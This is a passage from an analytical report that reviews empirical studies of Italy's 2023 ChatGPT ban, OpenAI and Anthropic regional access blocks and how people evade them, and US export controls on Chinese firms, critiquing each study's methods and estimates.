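| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 GitHub users | Austria, France | 27–28 March against 3–4 April | Chance of publishing a release on a given day | Down about 50% among users who listed an organisation; no clear change among others |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | 36,358 GitHub users | Austria, France, Spain | 27–30 March against 3–6 April | Chance of any output on a given day; issues closed; pull requests merged | No clear change in output overall; more output and merges from newer users; fewer issues closed by experienced ones |
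| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 GitHub users | France, Portugal | 4 February to 26 May | Weekly counts of coding, knowledge sharing and new programming languages | Coding down 6.4% and new languages down 8.4% during the ban; knowledge sharing up 9.6% afterwards |
| Bertomeu and colleagues, 2023 | Italian firms | Firms less exposed to generative AI | The ban period | Stock returns | About 9% lower |
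| Bertomeu and colleagues, 2025 | Analysts in Italy | Foreign analysts covering the same firm | The ban period | Earnings forecasts; signs of AI-written text | Fewer forecasts and less AI use |

### The 50% fall

In the summary of their 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky say that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% for two business days. That figure covers only releases, which are rare. On an average day, about 2.4% of users who listed an organisation published one, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly 9% to 91%. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no clear change in broader measures of activity, such as commits and pull requests combined.

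They attributed the drop in releases to developers losing time looking for ways around the ban. On Monday 3 April, the first working day after the ban began, Google searches for VPNs jumped in Italy compared with other EU countries. Over that week, the number of Italians using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, rose by about 9%. From that Wednesday, the drop in releases was no longer distinguishable from zero. But developers may also have postponed their releases by a few days, in which case little output was lost.

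In their 2024 study, Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether each user produced a release, made a commit, or closed an issue or pull request on a given day. About 23% did at least one of these, and the ban raised that share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% range from −0.9 to +2.1. However, the daily chance that an Italian developer closed an issue, which they regard as more routine work, fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%.

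That result depends on allowing Italy and the comparison countries to follow separate straight-line trends, which Kreitmeir and Raschky had to estimate from only eight working days. Without these trends, the overall fall in closed issues nearly disappears, although experienced users still closed fewer.

### Four months of data

Bonabi and colleagues covered eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks after it. They matched Italian developers with French and Portuguese ones who had similar profiles and past activity. They added up each developer's weekly commits, pull requests and new projects. This total fell by 6.4% during the ban, with a 95% range of about 2% to 10%.

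The weekly estimates vary around this average. Coding fell by about 8% in the first week, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth. The declines in the second and third weeks are too small to distinguish from chance. Holidays may explain part of this pattern. The first week led up to Easter, and the fourth included Italy's national holiday on 25 April. France, which supplied about four fifths of the comparison developers before matching, has no holiday on that date. Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for the number of working days, but this would not account for Italians who took extra days off around a holiday.

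Both studies also calculate their margins of error as though each developer were a separate test of the ban. But there was only one ban, in one country, and anything else that affected Italian developers in April 2023 would have affected many of them at once. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the published ranges imply, however many developers the data include.

Bonabi and colleagues measured skill acquisition by counting the programming languages that a developer used for the first time. The 8.4% fall in this count is significant only at the 10% level. The count can also include languages that a developer barely learned, because ChatGPT can help a programmer write something in an unfamiliar language. The fall may therefore mean that fewer developers tried a new language, not that they learned less.

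The result for knowledge sharing is even weaker. Reviews, issue reports and discussions did not clearly change during the ban, but in the four weeks after access returned they were 9.6% above their pre-ban level. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the restored tool freed time for helping others. But developers had the same tool before the ban, and losing it did not noticeably reduce their knowledge sharing. Something else that happened in Italy in May could equally have caused the rise.

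### Did beginners lose or gain?

The two teams disagree most about less experienced developers. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that these developers became about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day. Bonabi and colleagues found that novices produced 15.2% less during the ban, while more experienced developers showed no clear change.

Either result could be true. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Beginners are probably worst at spotting such errors, so they might work better without the tool. But Bonabi and colleagues argue that beginners relied on ChatGPT because they lacked the expertise to maintain their output without it.

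The length of the study window does not explain the gap in the overall results. Bonabi and colleagues also estimated the effect using only the first week of the ban, which covers almost the same days as the 2024 study, and found that coding by all developers fell by 8.7%. They did not publish a separate first-week figure for novices, so novices could have had a brief early gain.

The studies' different definitions of a beginner don't explain the opposite signs either. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted anyone who had opened an account in 2017 or later, about half their sample, whereas Bonabi and colleagues counted only the newest quarter of users. In Bonabi and colleagues' longer study, the middle half of users by experience also produced less, by about 5%, though that could be chance. Adding them to the novices would make the fall smaller but not turn it into a rise. The choice of comparison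 countries seems to matter little, since Kreitmeir and Raschky's results held when they dropped each one in turn.

Evasion should push both teams' estimates towards zero, but it is unlikely to turn a loss into a gain. Bonabi and colleagues used their first-week estimate as a check on evasion, reasoning that few people would have adopted VPNs by then. The jump in searches on the first working day makes that assumption doubtful. Bonabi and colleagues also found that coding fell by 5.2% in projects whose languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects whose languages it did not fully support. Copilot may have softened the loss by serving as a substitute, but the two estimates are too imprecise to tell.

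A more promising explanation is that the teams measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure counts a developer who makes one commit in a day the same as one who makes twenty. In Bonabi and colleagues' weekly totals, the most active developers carry much more weight. If the ban led more beginners to make a small contribution while the most active developers cut back heavily, the first measure would rise and the second would fall.

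Two results also cast doubt on the gain itself. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested many outcomes in several groups, which makes some false positives likely. After they corrected for this, the rise in beginners' output was no longer significant at the 5% level under any of their three definitions. To check for seasonal effects, they repeated the analysis for the week before Easter 2022, when Italy had no ban. Beginners' output rose by 1.6 points in that test, compared with 1.9 points in 2023. The 2022 estimate is imprecise and the true effect could be zero, but newer Italian users may also be more active than their peers in the week before Easter.

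Working time may have changed too. Among less experienced Italians, the average time between the first and last GitHub action of the day grew by about eight minutes, from a typical 51. Some of the extra output may therefore reflect longer hours rather than faster work. (The gap also widens automatically when someone records more actions, so it is an imperfect measure of hours.)

The improvement in quality survived the correction for multiple tests, but it may reflect an increase in quantity. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured quality by the share of a user's closed pull requests that project owners merged. Their data contain a value for every user on every day, so days with no closed pull request must count as zero. A user who closes pull requests on more days can then score higher even if owners accept the same proportion. The chance of having any pull request merged rose by 1.2 points, exactly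 as much as the quality measure.

On balance, Bonabi and colleagues have the stronger evidence about how much beginners produced. Their baseline is eight weeks rather than four days, and the estimated loss for beginners is large compared with its margin of error. They did not measure code quality, so beginners may have written less but better code without ChatGPT.

### Stock prices and analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues estimated that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse on the stock market during the ban than less exposed Italian firms. A press release from WashU, Bertomeu's university, gives the figure as 8.7% but describes the comparison as one with similar European stocks. A comparison within Italy removes the effect of news about the whole Italian market but not of news about the industries most exposed to AI, such as professional and technology services, whereas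 a comparison with similar firms abroad removes the effect of the industry news but not of the Italian news.

The nine per cent estimate is too large to reflect only the profits lost during the ban. If a firm's shares are worth fifteen years of its current profit, losing all profit for four weeks would reduce its value by only about half a per cent. Nobody knew in early April when the ban would end, so investors may have expected it to last or stricter rules to follow. If they did not, other news must have hurt the same firms. The estimate is therefore better evidence of investors' fears than of what Italian firms lost.

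The study of analysts is better controlled because Bertomeu and colleagues compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same firm, so news about the firm affected both groups. During the ban, the analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts, and software for detecting AI-written text indicated that they also used AI less. This supports the view that the ban reduced use despite the VPNs.

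The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for Italian shares also widened, according to WashU, a sign that some investors feared trading with better-informed ones. Foreign investors could still use ChatGPT, and the gap widened most for firms that had few of them.

Later researchers have used ChatGPT outages as natural experiments. *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), a Marginal Revolution blog post, quotes part of the abstract of one such study, by Cheng, Lin and Zhao. They found that individual trades moved prices less and returns varied less during outages, and they interpret this as a sign that fewer people were trading on information. An outage affects everyone at once, but foreign investors kept access to ChatGPT during Italy's ban, so the ban could put Italian investors at a disadvantage as well as depriving them of the tool's help.

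Outages are useful for research because they happen repeatedly and independently of national politics. But they usually last hours, so users can often just wait, and their behavior is a poor guide to what people do when they expect to lose access for years.

### Applying the results elsewhere

Italy is a rich country, and the studies mostly cover programmers and financial professionals. In a poorer country, fewer people may use AI at work, which would reduce the total loss, but those who do may have fewer experienced colleagues to ask for help. The GitHub studies also cover only public projects, so they miss most of the code that companies write for themselves.

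The ban's four weeks were long enough to disrupt work but too short for firms to retrain staff, build their own tools or move jobs abroad. A permanent restriction could therefore do less harm than the Italian results suggest if people adapt, or more harm if investment leaves the country.

The technology has also changed. In early 2023 ChatGPT answered questions and wrote fragments of code, whereas frontier models now carry out long programming tasks. Losing access to one today would probably disrupt a heavy user's work more. But today's users can switch to capable open-weight models. Bonabi and colleagues date the public release of Meta's Llama, an early open-weight model, to July 2023, after the ban had ended.

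The studies contain almost no evidence about safety. Whether a project's owners accept a change is a rough guide to its quality, but owners may overlook security flaws, and none of the GitHub researchers counted these. They also did not measure whether the ban improved privacy, which was its purpose. OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns before access returned, so the ban may have protected users' data even if some of them lost working time.

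## Company blocks on users in China, Russia and Iran

OpenAI has never officially offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, which it left off its list of supported countries when it launched the chatbot in November 2022. Anthropic does not serve them either. Studies of these blocks directly concern access to AI models, and the blocks have lasted long enough for people to adapt, unlike Italy's four-week loss of ChatGPT. But OpenAI's block began the day ChatGPT came out, so there is no earlier period with access to compare it with. Most of the data also come from China, which builds its own frontier models and is therefore less of an adopting country than Russia or Iran.

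### The companies' rules

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* lists the places where people may use the chatbot. A separate list covers OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the models. In mid-2026 the API list left out China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela, but included Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen. OpenAI warns that people who use its services from unsupported places, or offer them to others there, may lose their accounts. It also blocks customers who pay with a method from an unsupported country.

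OpenAI's list of supported countries used to be shorter. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) reconstructs the list's history, partly from archived web pages. Ukraine gained access in February 2023, Saudi Arabia in August, and Egypt, Vietnam and Cameroon by early November. At first OpenAI required users to have a phone number and an IP address from a supported country. On 9 July 2024 it took further steps to block users in unsupported countries, because it kept detecting API traffic from China.

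Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make its regional policy part of the contract with business customers. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains why Anthropic extended the policy to foreign firms more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions. Chinese companies had kept using Claude through subsidiaries abroad, and Chinese law can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Anthropic also feared that they would use distillation to build competing models. As a result, a Chinese-owned company in Southeast Asia may be unable to use Claude even if its local competitors can.

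Anthropic tightened enforcement during 2026. From 8 July it could ask consumer users, but not business customers, for government identification and biometric data, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026). According to Chang's *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (2026), the company stepped up detection around the same time, after reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had accessed Claude indirectly. In early October, users in Hong Kong reported a wave of account closures, according to CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026).

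A new version of Anthropic's regional policy took effect on 12 November. It bars organisations registered in unsupported countries, wherever their staff are, and also applies to Claude accessed through cloud platforms and resellers. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* notes that Anthropic calls this a clarification of earlier rules. Citizenship alone does not exclude anyone, so a Russian who works for an independent firm in a supported country may use Claude, as The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026) points out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI set 20 November as the start date for screening outside services that give users direct access to its models.

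The rules also affect people they were probably not meant for. Anthropic serves Ukraine except for Crimea and four other regions, and the exclusion follows regional borders rather than the front line. People in the Ukrainian-held cities of Zaporizhzhia and Kherson therefore lost access, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *ШІ-сервіс Claude більше недоступний у Запоріжжі та Херсоні*. In China, enforcement is uneven. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users said their accounts were closed after they verified their identity with a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude.

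### Bans by governments

*Between Regulation and Accessibility* (Xie, Li and Cheng, 2025) reports that China's government has also banned foreign services, including Gemini, Claude and Copilot, and that its internet filters keep people from reaching ChatGPT. If OpenAI and Anthropic dropped their blocks, most Chinese residents would still need a workaround, so studies of China measure the combined effect of the company blocks and the state's restrictions. CNews attributes Claude's absence from Russia to Anthropic's list of supported countries, so lifting the company's block would probably make more difference there than in China.

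### ChatGPT in scientific abstracts

Bao and colleagues examined whether the blocks reduced scientists' use of ChatGPT by studying preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. Their data, from 2019 to March 2024, include about 234,000 preprints from the biomedical sites bioRxiv and medRxiv and a sample of about 106,000 from arXiv, which mainly covers computer science, physics and mathematics.

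They could not observe use directly, so they trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before it existed, using six different prompts. The classifier learned to tell the originals from the polished versions by their wording, since ChatGPT overused some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and underused others. It averaged the probability estimates from four standard statistical methods and counted an abstract as ChatGPT-assisted if the average was above one half.

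In tests on other abstracts, the classifier wrongly flagged about 2% of unpolished biomedical abstracts and 4% of unpolished arXiv abstracts. It missed about 4% of polished biomedical abstracts and 7% of polished arXiv abstracts. Its errors were not significantly more common for abstracts from blocked countries, which matters because some detectors misclassify non-native writers' English as machine text. The classifier also correctly flagged nearly all of 70 published papers whose authors had declared using AI.

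By August 2023 it flagged about 12.6% of all preprints. The share was 22.3% in China and 11.1% in countries with legal access. Other blocked countries generally fell between the two.

Bao and colleagues say in their abstract that ChatGPT use was 7.7% higher in blocked countries, which must mean 7.7 percentage points. China, where the rate was 22.3%, supplied over 80% of the preprints from those countries. Even if nobody in the other blocked countries had used ChatGPT, the group's average would have been at least $0.8 \times 22.3 \approx 17.8\%$, or 6.7 points above the countries with access. A relative difference of 7.7% would have been a gap of less than one point.

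Bao and colleagues then adjusted for month and field of research. They looked separately at the period before 6 February 2023, when ChatGPT was the only major public chatbot. The table gives the gap in percentage points between blocked countries and countries with access, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

| Preprints | Up to 5 February 2023 | Up to March 2024 |
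|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv and medRxiv | 0.0 (± 1.8) | +7.9 (± 1.4) |
| arXiv | −2.1 (± 2.5) | +2.2 (± 1.6) |
| Both, selected Asian countries only | −0.7 (± 2.2) | +2.2 (± 1.6) |

The longer period includes seven months in which people in China could legally use Ernie Bot, a chatbot that the Chinese company Baidu opened to the public at the end of August 2023. Some of the text the classifier flagged may therefore have come from Chinese models. But Chinese models cannot explain much of the gap in August 2023, when only invited users could use Ernie Bot.

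### Does the Asian comparison rule out higher demand?

A block can greatly reduce use and still leave it higher than in countries with access if people in the blocked countries want the tool more. Scientists who are not native English speakers have more to gain from a program that polishes English. Bao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only Asian countries where English is neither an official language nor a language of education. The blocked group included China, and the group with access included South Korea. Over the longer period, use was again higher in the blocked group.

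This comparison reduces the difference in demand but does not remove it. Chinese and South Korean scientists may face different pressure to publish in English, or differ in how easily they can pay a human editor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of Chinese abstracts would have been written with help from ChatGPT without a block, that the block cut this to 15%, and that the Korean share was 13%. Use would be 2 points higher in China than in South Korea, even though the block had cut Chinese use by a quarter.

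In the first ten weeks, few scientists anywhere had started using ChatGPT, so even a large proportional reduction in use could be smaller than the margin of error. A better test would follow countries that gained access during 2023, such as Egypt and Vietnam, and compare the change in their use with the change in similar countries. The data contain too few preprints from those countries for this test, because nearly all the preprints from blocked countries came from China, Russia and Iran.

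The study is much stronger evidence that people got around the blocks. After allowing for false positives, close to a fifth of Chinese preprints in August 2023 showed signs of ChatGPT use.

Scientists who used ChatGPT may not have gained much recognition. Bao and colleagues compared preprints by the same senior author and found that biomedical preprints written with it ranked about two percentiles higher for views and downloads. They found no clear difference in citations or in the standing of the journals that later published the papers. They did not measure whether authors saved time or wrote more papers, which could be the larger benefit.

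### AI-written code

Programmers show the opposite pattern. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of the code in public Python projects on GitHub came from AI in December 2024. The estimated share was 30.1% in the United States, compared with 15.4% in Russia and 11.7% in China. India (21.6%), France (23.2%) and Germany (24.3%) were in between.

They too used a classifier, which they applied to functions, short blocks of code that each do one job. For training, they collected functions written by people, mostly in 2018. They had one language model describe each function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. Given a random pair of one human and one AI function, the classifier rates the AI one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. The data cover all American users but only a sample of 2,000 per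 quarter in each of the other countries.

Both studies could be right, because they measure different kinds of use. A scientist who polishes an abstract needs a chatbot for a few minutes and can borrow a friend's account. A programmer who writes a third of their code with AI needs reliable access every day, often through a tool that an employer has to approve and pay for. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that sanctions do little to stop individuals from using language models but may matter more for coding inside firms. Their data cover only public projects, so they cannot test this directly. Chinese scientists also gain more than American scientists from help with English, whereas programmers in both countries write the same Python.

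Measurement problems could also explain part of the contrast. A classifier may be worse at recognising code from models unlike those that produced its training examples, and Chinese programmers have more reason to use Chinese models. Many Chinese programmers also share code on Gitee, a Chinese alternative to GitHub. Those who use GitHub may have closer ties abroad and easier access to foreign AI, which would make the true Chinese share lower than 11.7%. The sample could also be biased in the opposite direction.

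The two studies also cover different dates, and OpenAI tightened its enforcement between them, in July 2024. This change cannot be the whole explanation, because Daniotti and colleagues found slower adoption in China and Russia from 2023 onwards.

Even if the blocks caused the whole shortfall, the loss of output would have been modest. Daniotti and colleagues compared the same American programmers at different times and found that a rise in the AI-written share from zero to 30% was associated with 2.4% more commits. If the effect is proportional, closing the gap of about 10 points between China and India in that share would have raised Chinese programmers' commits by about 0.8%. Daniotti and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to isolate cause and effect. They also cite a randomised trial and two natural experiments with larger effects, which average 8.2% at the American level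 of use and would imply a loss of about 2.7%. Both estimates are for the tools of 2024, which did far less of a programmer's work than current ones.

### When the comparison group evades the block

Some researchers use the blocks to study ChatGPT's effects in places where it was available. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions, with sites whose users made little use of ChatGPT. These were similar Russian and Chinese sites, and mathematics forums, where the chatbot was less helpful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites.

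Evasion makes this estimate too small. If programmers on the comparison sites use ChatGPT a fraction $a$ as much as those on Stack Overflow, and the effect is proportional to use, the comparison yields

$$\hat{\delta} = \delta(1 - a)$$

where $\delta$ is the true effect. With $a$ at one quarter, an estimated fall of 25% would mean a true fall of about 33%, and with $a$ at one half, a fall of 50%. If programmers in blocked countries had used ChatGPT as much as Bao and colleagues found that scientists did, the Russian and Chinese sites would have declined about as much as Stack Overflow, and the comparison would have shown almost nothing. The gap that did appear fits better with the lower use that Daniotti and colleagues found among programmers, though Stack Overflow may also have been losing users for other reasons.

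The result suggests that the blocked countries may benefit in one way, because programmers who cannot ask a chatbot keep posting questions in public, where others can read the answers without using AI.

### Who gets through, and what that means for safety

Getting around a block takes money, contacts or technical knowledge. In mid-2024 Xie and colleagues interviewed 15 undergraduates at one of China's most prestigious universities, all of whom had used Chinese chatbots. Two computer science students had legal access to ChatGPT through internships and study in the United States. Two others, in philosophy and clinical medicine, had never used it because they had no way to access it. One student lost access when she broke up with a boyfriend abroad whose account she shared. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, so the interviews cannot show how common each situation is. Access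 is probably harder for students at less privileged universities.

Large organisations have more ways to get around the blocks. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Ant had used Anthropic's coding tool through workarounds. In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI laboratories of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It said companies including Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had evaded its regional limits with thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to CNews. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so its accusation needs independent confirmation.

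The most serious known case of users getting around a block is the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, because Anthropic most wanted to exclude state-backed users. Nobody can infer from one detected campaign how many other attackers the block deterred or delayed. But a state-backed group can put far more effort into getting through than a student can, so the block probably excludes many harmless users for each determined attacker it stops.

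Evading the blocks creates risks for both users and developers. One student told Xie and colleagues that classmates who paid intermediaries for ChatGPT could not be sure they were reaching the real model. They might be getting answers from a weaker model with different safeguards, and the intermediary could read whatever they typed. When many customers share an account or disguise their location, developers find it harder to trace suspicious activity to one person. Stricter identity checks may partly solve this, but some of the users they exclude will switch to open-weight models.

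## US export controls on Chinese firms

US export controls withhold goods, chips and technical knowledge from Chinese firms. The controls in this section do not restrict access to AI models, and China builds frontier models as well as using them, so the case is only a comparison for adopting countries. But it shows how firms respond when a foreign government cuts off something they need. People often claim that such restrictions speed up innovation, as the Napoleonic blockade seems to have done for French cotton spinning. Iran and North Korea publish too little data to test this claim, but China keeps detailed records of firms' imports, research and patents.

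### The 2007 rule

In June 2007 BIS issued what became known as the China Military Catch-All Rule. It covered dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. American exporters needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that a listed product would have a military use in China. Exporters often could not trace a Chinese buyer's ties to the army, so many stopped making any sale that might break the rule.

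BIS's draft of July 2006 listed 77 product groups. After public comments and a review, BIS dropped 18 and kept 59. The final list included jet engines, lasers, optical fibres and computer-controlled lathes. The dropped goods included textile machinery, gear-cutting machines and multimeters. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese manufacturers that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with a comparison group that had imported some of the 18 dropped products but none of the controlled ones. The sample covers about 10,400 firms from 2000 to 2013.

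Relative to the comparison firms, the exposed firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% in value. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. But part of this fall may come from how Liu and colleagues formed the groups. Every exposed firm had imported a controlled product at least once before 2007, and some would have stopped buying anyway. The comparison firms had imported none, so their imports could only rise. Imports also fell in an additional analysis that compares products instead of firms and is less open to this problem, but those falls were significant only at the 10% level at best.

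Firms exposed to the export controls increased their R&D spending by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. Patent applications in technologies related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1% and other applications by 41.6%, so the firms did more than try to replace the missing imports. The increases came mainly from private firms and were larger among firms that had patented before.

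These percentages are increases from a low base. Each firm filed the equivalent of about 0.24 patent applications a year before 2007, so a rise of 41.3% is roughly one extra application a year for every ten firms.

The figure for R&D also depends on a technical choice. In a typical year before 2007, about two thirds of the firms reported no R&D, and the logarithm of zero does not exist. Liu and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine instead:

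$$\text{asinh}(y) = \ln\left(y + \sqrt{y^2 + 1}\right)$$

For large values this function behaves like a logarithm, and it equals zero when $y$ is zero. But the smaller the unit of measurement, the more weight it gives to a firm that goes from no R&D to some. The estimated coefficient on R&D spending was 0.395, and the share of firms with any R&D rose by 3.6 percentage points. Measuring R&D in units a thousand times smaller would add about $0.036 \times \ln 1000 \approx 0.25$ to the coefficient, raising the estimated increase from 49% to about 90% for the same spending. The estimate is therefore better evidence that R&D rose than of how much it rose.

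### Were the dropped goods a fair comparison?

BIS had considered both sets of goods sensitive enough to control, so their importers should be more alike than two random groups of importers. The two groups' R&D and patenting also showed no sign of diverging before 2007.

BIS chose which goods to drop mainly by their military usefulness, then by the extent of US exports, and then by availability from other countries. The goods that stayed on the list were therefore more useful to an army. If the Chinese government increased its support for military technology at about the same time, importers of lasers and navigation equipment might have patented more even without the American rule. Similar trends before 2007 do not rule this out. Liu and colleagues controlled for changes that affected a whole county in a given year, but a national programme for particular technologies could still influence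 the result.

The definition of exposure also made the groups unequal. A firm counted as exposed if it had imported even one controlled product. Firms that import many kinds of equipment were therefore more likely to count as exposed, and they may be more sophisticated than other firms.

Liu and colleagues tried two alternative comparisons. One matched each exposed firm with a firm of similar size, productivity, R&D and patenting. The other, synthetic difference-in-differences, weighted the comparison firms so that their earlier trend followed the exposed firms' trend. The table gives the estimated effects on the share of firms with each activity, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

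| Outcome | Main estimate | Matched firms | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any R&D | +3.6 (± 2.2) | +2.2 (± 3.3) | +2.3 (± 3.5) |
| Any patent application | +2.8 (± 1.6) | +5.3 (± 3.5) | +1.5 (± 3.1) |
| Any application related to controlled goods | +1.1 (± 0.6) | +6.7 (± 2.5) | +1.2 (± 1.2) |

Only the rise in related patents is distinguishable from zero in all three columns. Before 2007, 83% of the matched firms did R&D in a typical year, compared with 32% in the full sample, so the matched results mostly describe firms that were already innovating.

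Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods increased their related patent applications by 361% relative to suppliers of the dropped goods, from about 2 to 9 a year for every 100 firms. Their R&D spending and total patenting did not clearly rise, so the firms may have redirected their research without expanding it.

The supplier result is weakened by the tax records that link suppliers to buyers, which begin only in 2014 and which Liu and colleagues applied to earlier years. Companies that developed a substitute after 2007 and won customers with it would appear as suppliers, but those that tried and failed would not. The same selection affects the comparison suppliers, but probably less, because their customers could still buy American products.

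After the rule, the exposed firms' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison firms, though the fall in sales is significant only at the 10% level.

### Firms on the Entity List

While the 2007 rule restricted certain products, the Entity List, also run by BIS, names organisations that the US government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. A supplier needs a licence to send a listed firm almost anything covered by US export rules, and for most listed Chinese firms the default is to refuse. BIS added the telecommunications company Huawei in 2019 and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, in 2020.

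*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses financial records from 2012 to 2024 to compare firms listed under US export controls with unlisted firms in the same industries. It estimates that over the five years after listing, revenue was on average 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, employment 33% lower and total assets 36% lower. The estimated loss of revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth. But only firms listed before 2020 had five years of data after listing, so some of that growth may reflect changes in which firms are in the sample.

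Albertson and colleagues had usable data for only 149 of 1,227 listed Chinese firms. They required at least three years of accounts after listing, which excluded firms that closed soon afterwards. This may make the losses look too small, and it weakens the finding that listing had no clear effect on firms' solvency. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, funded the study.

Albertson and colleagues suggest that some of the lost revenue may come from customers who treat a listing as a warning and buy elsewhere, rather than from the loss of American parts. The estimates may also include the effects of other sanctions, because the United States can put the same firm on several lists, including one that restricts American investment.

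Studies disagree about how being listed under US export controls affects a firm's patenting. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank working paper, compared firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patenting histories. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when each patent was weighted by how often later patents cited it. Applications filed abroad also fell, though a firm that loses foreign customers has less reason to seek patents in their countries.

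The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with US inventors. Firms with no earlier American partners filed more patents in some estimates. This fits the evidence from the First World War, when scientists who relied on foreign research lost the most. After listing, Chinese firms had fewer American co-inventors per patent and more from Japan, South Korea and other advanced Asian economies. Cao and colleagues also found a smaller decline among the firms with the most patents.

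Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, also combined matching with difference-in-differences but found the opposite, that listing increased innovation in the listed firms and elsewhere in their industries. Liu, Ruan and Zheng, in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, likewise report more innovation among listed firms, their Chinese competitors and their Chinese suppliers.

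### Why the studies disagree

Separating controls on products from controls on named firms resolves some of the disagreement. A manufacturer that could no longer import an American lathe after 2007 could still buy other American goods, and its customers had no new reason to avoid it. A firm on the Entity List may lose many inputs at once, along with research partners and customers. It is therefore plausible that product controls encouraged research and reduced sales only slightly, while controls on named firms caused large losses.

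Patents and firm size also measure different things. A firm can patent more while it shrinks, as the importers affected by the 2007 rule appear to have done. The difference matters most when researchers measure R&D relative to a firm's size. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that listing raised R&D intensity by 16.58% in the following year. But if R&D stays the same and total assets fall by a fraction $d$, the ratio of R&D to assets still rises by

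$$\frac{1}{1-d} - 1$$

In *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, Hayakawa and Yang (2025) studied companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. They found that in the first year after a company was added to the US export control list, its R&D spending showed no clear change and its total assets fell by about 6%. A fall of that size would raise the ratio of R&D spending to assets by 6.4% even if R&D spending stayed the same. Assets would have had to fall by about 14% to produce the whole 16.58% increase. Hayakawa and Yang note that Hu and colleagues also found a rise in R&D spending itself, but did not adjust for how the US government selects firms.

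Hayakawa and Yang found a 6% fall in assets, much smaller than the 36% in Albertson and colleagues' study, and the fall was not statistically significant when they used another estimator. Hayakawa and Yang measured the change mainly in the first year, whereas Albertson and colleagues averaged it over five years. Hayakawa and Yang also counted every publicly traded company in a sanctioned business group as sanctioned, even if the United States had not named it, which probably dilutes the estimated effect.

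Government subsidies complicate all these results. Hayakawa and Yang found that subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23%. The increase was concentrated among firms that faced a presumption of refusal, while firms whose applications were judged case by case built up inventories. The studies therefore measure the combined effect of American restrictions and China's response. Firms in an adopting country that could not afford similar subsidies might cut research after losing the same inputs.

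Selection may also bias comparisons between listed and unlisted firms. Hayakawa and Yang found that the United States was more likely to list productive firms and firms that already received large subsidies. If such firms were already growing faster than others, a simple comparison would overstate any gain in research and understate any shrinkage. Matching listed firms with similar unlisted ones reduces this bias only for characteristics that researchers can observe, which do not include secret military contracts. Both Cao and colleagues and Anwar and colleagues used matching, so its use cannot fully explain the dispute over patents.

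The timing of the effects is also uncertain. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, by Yu, Wang and Zhang, studied listed Chinese companies from 2010 to 2017 and found that controls hurt innovation at first and pushed firms towards more internal R&D later. By contrast, SCCEI's *How Does "Decoupling" Affect Firm Performance and Innovation*, a Stanford research brief on work by Han, Jiang and Mei, associates the separation of American and Chinese technology with more Chinese patents in the short term but lower productivity and market value after two to three years. The brief suggests that firms bore the cost of "reinventing the wheel".

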